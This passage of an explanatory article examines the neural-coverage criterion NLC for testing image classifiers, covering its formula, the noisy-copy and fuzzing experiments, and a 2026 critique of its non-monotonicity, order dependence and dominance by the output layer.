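over the inputs in the suite. The covariance is positive if the two neurons tend to rise together and negative if one tends to fall as the other rises. A neuron's covariance with itself is its variance. For a network whose layers each have m neurons (m can differ between layers),

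NLC = sum over layers of (1 / m²) × Σᵢ Σⱼ |covariance of i and j|

Suppose a layer has two neurons, and two images produce the activations (0, 0) and (2, 2). Each neuron's variance is 1 and their covariance is 1, so the layer's NLC is (1 + 1 + 1 + 1) / 4 = 1.

NLC is fairly quick to compute. On ResNet50, a larger relative of ResNet-20, it took 4.4 seconds for 10,000 CIFAR-10 images, compared with 2.3 seconds for neuron coverage.

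Although NLC has no threshold, rescaling a ReLU neuron by c still changes it, because this multiplies the neuron's variance by c².

### Noisy copies of a hundred images

No one knows the true diversity of a test suite, so Yuan and colleagues built suites whose ranking by diversity they considered obvious. They made noisy copies of 100 test images to create one suite the size of the full test set and another ten times as large. They argue that a good criterion should give the highest value to the real test set and the lowest to the smaller suite of copies. The table gives their results for ResNet50 on CIFAR-10, where the test set has 10,000 images. Each figure is the increase over the training set's coverage, in percentage points except for surprise coverage (number of new intervals) and NLC (its own units).

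| Criterion | Test set | 10,000 noisy copies | 100,000 noisy copies |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neuron coverage (0.75) | 2.15 | 2.52 | 4.54 |
| 1,000-multisection | 3.99 | 10.64 | 10.78 |
| Boundary | 0 | 1.75 | 4.85 |
| Top-10 | 0.38 | 0.36 | 0.68 |
| Surprise (distance) | 146 | 307 | 426 |
| NLC | 1.03 | 0.05 | 0.47 |

NLC was the only criterion that produced the expected ranking for every network and dataset. The older criteria usually ranked the 100,000 noisy copies first. Yuan and colleagues conclude that most of these criteria respond to the number of images rather than their diversity.

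That can't be the whole explanation. For multisection coverage, 10,000 noisy copies scored far above the 10,000 real images, and using ten times as many copies barely raised the score. The noise itself seems to have moved activations into parts of their range that training images hadn't reached. Results on text support this. The researchers shuffled the words of 100 film reviews instead of adding noise, and in 17 of 26 settings the older criteria ranked the real reviews above the same number of shuffled ones.

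NLC also appears to depend on the number of inputs. In another experiment, the researchers fed random inputs to BigGAN, a network that generates pictures, and varied the number of inputs while keeping all ten classes. NLC was 1,052 with 32,000 inputs, 776 with half as many and 654 with a tenth as many. On average, the covariance of random samples from the same source shouldn't depend on sample size. A likely cause is that Yuan and colleagues added a rule to the formula that lets NLC change only when new inputs raise it, so a larger sample gives it more chances to rise.

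### Using NLC to generate tests

The strongest evidence for NLC comes from a different experiment, which used it to guide a search for failures. A fuzzer started with 1,000 images and repeatedly altered them, for example by blurring, rotating or brightening them. It kept an altered image if the image raised coverage under the chosen criterion.

On CIFAR-10, the NLC search produced 10,000 images, of which the network misclassified 8,716. Random alterations produced 4,730 failures in 10,000 images, and the neuron coverage search produced 1,063 failures in the 1,817 images it kept. On ImageNet, NLC found 9,975 failures and random alterations found 6,448. The wrong answers covered 732 classes with NLC and 595 with random alterations, so NLC's failures were also more varied by that measure.

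This comparison is fairer than the one in Ren and colleagues' similar search on language models, because the random method also returned its altered images to the queue. But the fuzzer limited only how much each alteration could change an image, so images could drift far from the originals over several rounds. On CIFAR-10, the NLC images had a Fréchet distance of 168 from the originals, slightly better than the 186 for the random method. Two sets of ordinary photographs from the same source would score close to 0, so some of the images were probably poor tests.

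### When more tests mean less coverage

Kim, Humbatova and colleagues (2026), in *Revisiting "Revisiting Neuron Coverage for DNN Testing"*, accept the fuzzing experiment but argue that NLC isn't a coverage criterion. They hold that a coverage criterion should be monotonic, meaning that adding tests never lowers it, and shouldn't depend on the order of the tests. (Kim and a co-author, Yoo, had helped to develop surprise coverage, one of the criteria that NLC outperformed.)

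The formula for NLC isn't monotonic, so adding inputs to a test suite can lower its score. Suppose two inputs give a neuron activations of +10 and −10, so its variance is 100. Adding inputs with activations of +5 and −5 lowers the variance to (100 + 100 + 25 + 25) / 4 = 62.5. Aghababaeyan and colleagues noted the same weakness in the standard deviation, which is also higher for a few extreme values than for an even spread.

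Because NLC includes covariances, it can also fall when a tester adds new combinations of activations. In the two-neuron layer, the images that gave (0, 0) and (2, 2) had an NLC of 1. Adding images that give (0, 2) and (2, 0) completes the set of combinations, but the covariance drops to 0 and NLC falls to (1 + 1 + 0 + 0) / 4 = 0.5. Similarly, if every scene in a suite has both a car and a stop sign or neither, the suite lacks scenes with only one of them, and adding those scenes can lower its NLC.

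The rule that NLC may only rise was meant to deal with such cases, but it makes the result depend on the order of the tests. If the inputs with activations of +10 and −10 come first, NLC is 100 and the rule discards the other two. If +5 and −5 come first, NLC starts at 25 and rises to 62.5. When Kim and colleagues shuffled each test set 20 times, the lowest NLC was 0.84% to 4.22% below the highest on CIFAR-10, and 7.46% to 10.42% below it on ImageNet.

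This would be a problem for a developer who wants to know whether a recent change to the test suite helped. It is unlikely to reverse the rankings of real and noisy images, because the real ImageNet test set scored at least 14 times as high as the larger set of noisy copies. The comparison is rough, because the ImageNet scores are increases in coverage over the training set, while the shuffling experiment measured total coverage.

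NLC also has no maximum, so a tester can't use it to decide when to stop. Yuan and colleagues acknowledge this and advise developers to raise NLC as far as they can. They add that reaching 100% under an older criterion doesn't mean that testing is complete either. The CIFAR-10 training images alone can fully cover ResNet50's neurons at a threshold of 0.2.

### One layer dominates

NLC is a sum over all layers, but Kim and colleagues found that the last layer contributed over 89% of the total in every network they tested. This appears to be the output layer, because the neuron counts that Yuan and colleagues give for each network are exactly 990 higher in the ImageNet version than in the CIFAR-10 version, and ImageNet has 1,000 output classes to CIFAR-10's 10.

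If so, NLC mostly measures how much the network's output scores vary, and a tester could get nearly the same figure without looking at any hidden neurons. This may help explain why PGD images, which can push output scores to extremes, had an NLC of 22.9 on one CIFAR-10 network while the ordinary test images had 1.0. It also weakens the claim that NLC works because it captures how hidden neurons cooperate. Kim and colleagues recommend reporting each layer separately, though one test suite may then have higher coverage than another in some layers and lower coverage in others.

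They also suggest replacing the sum of covariances with the determinant of the covariance matrix, which measures the volume that the activations fill. This solves the problem with combinations. In the two-neuron layer, the determinant is 1 × 1 − 1 × 1 = 0 for the first two images and 1 × 1 − 0 × 0 = 1 for all four.

But the determinant is 0 if any neuron in the layer has the same activation on every input, as happens with a ReLU neuron that is never active. It is also 0 whenever the suite has no more images than the layer has neurons, so every suite of 100 images would score 0 on a layer of 100 neurons. Adding images can also lower the determinant, since for a single neuron it is the variance. Kim and colleagues say the determinant would leave NLC's fundamental problems unsolved.

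### Counterexamples to the assumed rankings

Kim and colleagues also dispute the assumption that the order of the suites was obvious. They point out that noisy copies of 100 images look like duplicates to a person but may produce quite varied activations in the network.

To test this, they compared activation histograms for the CIFAR-10 test set with those for sets of noisy copies of 100 images. The histograms were very similar when the 100 images were a random sample (a divergence of about 0.00006) and much less similar when they all came from one cluster (0.011). They conclude that noisy copies needn't be less diverse. But an average histogram shows only how often each range of activation occurs. A small representative sample can reproduce it closely and still contain far fewer distinct images, much as a poll of 1,000 people can match a country's age distribution.

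In another check, they grouped the 10,000 test images into 40 clusters and noted that 40 images, one from each cluster, were enough to cover them all. This is better evidence that the measure is coarse than that the 40 images are diverse. The original assumption that 10,000 photographs are more varied in content than noisy copies of 100 remains sensible.

Yuan and colleagues altered 1,000 test images with PGD or Carlini-Wagner while keeping the network's answers the same. Because the alterations caused no new failures, they assumed that these images should have lower coverage than the full test set, which was ten times as large. NLC ranked the two sets this way in every case, but strong activation coverage didn't. They concluded that strong activation coverage responds to the alterations themselves and not to a suite's ability to reveal faults.

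Kim and colleagues reply that such alterations move images closer to the point where the network changes its answer, which can make the images better tests of a slightly different network. They created 101 mutants by adding mistakes that developers typically make to the training program. The altered images exposed 46 of the mutants, and the original test set exposed 44.

A difference of two mutants could easily be due to chance. The altered set also seems to have come from the whole test set, so it was probably about ten times as large as the set in the original ranking. Still, the experiment shows that images which cause no failures in one network can expose faults in its mutants about as well as ordinary images can. This makes the assumed ranking doubtful, but it isn't enough evidence to reverse it.

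### Coverage, diversity and fault detection

Kim and colleagues argue more broadly that coverage, diversity and the ability to find faults are different properties. A suite of unusual inputs can be diverse and still leave most ordinary behaviour untested. A single test that crashes a program finds a fault, but it usually covers less code than a large suite that passes. This doesn't make statement coverage a bad measure of how much code the tests ran.

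This is a fair objection to experiments that assume coverage should rank test suites in the same order as diversity or failures do. It applies to Yuan and colleagues, who expected adversarial examples to have higher coverage than the test set, and to critics of coverage who count it as a defect when coverage falls as the share of adversarial examples rises. If every image in a suite fools the network in a similar way, low coverage may be the right result.

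The objection doesn't justify neuron coverage, however. Statement coverage needs no correlation to justify it, because a test can't expose a bug in a line it never runs. Neuron coverage has no equivalent guarantee, because even an inactive neuron can contribute to a failure. The case for it therefore depends on whether it correlates with something a tester wants, such as varied inputs or more distinct faults. Correlation studies are the right way to find out whether neuron coverage is useful, even though they can't show whether it is "correct".

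Studies of whether neuron coverage measures diversity need to state which kind of diversity they mean. Harel-Canada and colleagues used the evenness of the predicted classes, which depends only on the tested network's outputs, while Aghababaeyan and colleagues used features from a separate network. A criterion could do well by one standard and badly by the other. Similarly, the two versions of the frog are nearly identical as pictures but not in the tested network.

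For future comparisons, Kim and colleagues recommend using suites that each contain the previous one, so that their correct ranking isn't in dispute, and using planted or real faults rather than adversarial examples alone. Planted faults would be a clear improvement. Nested suites need an extra control, because any monotonic criterion will rank them correctly, including a simple count of the images. An informative test would compare two additions of the same size, one with new kinds of image and one with more of the old kinds.
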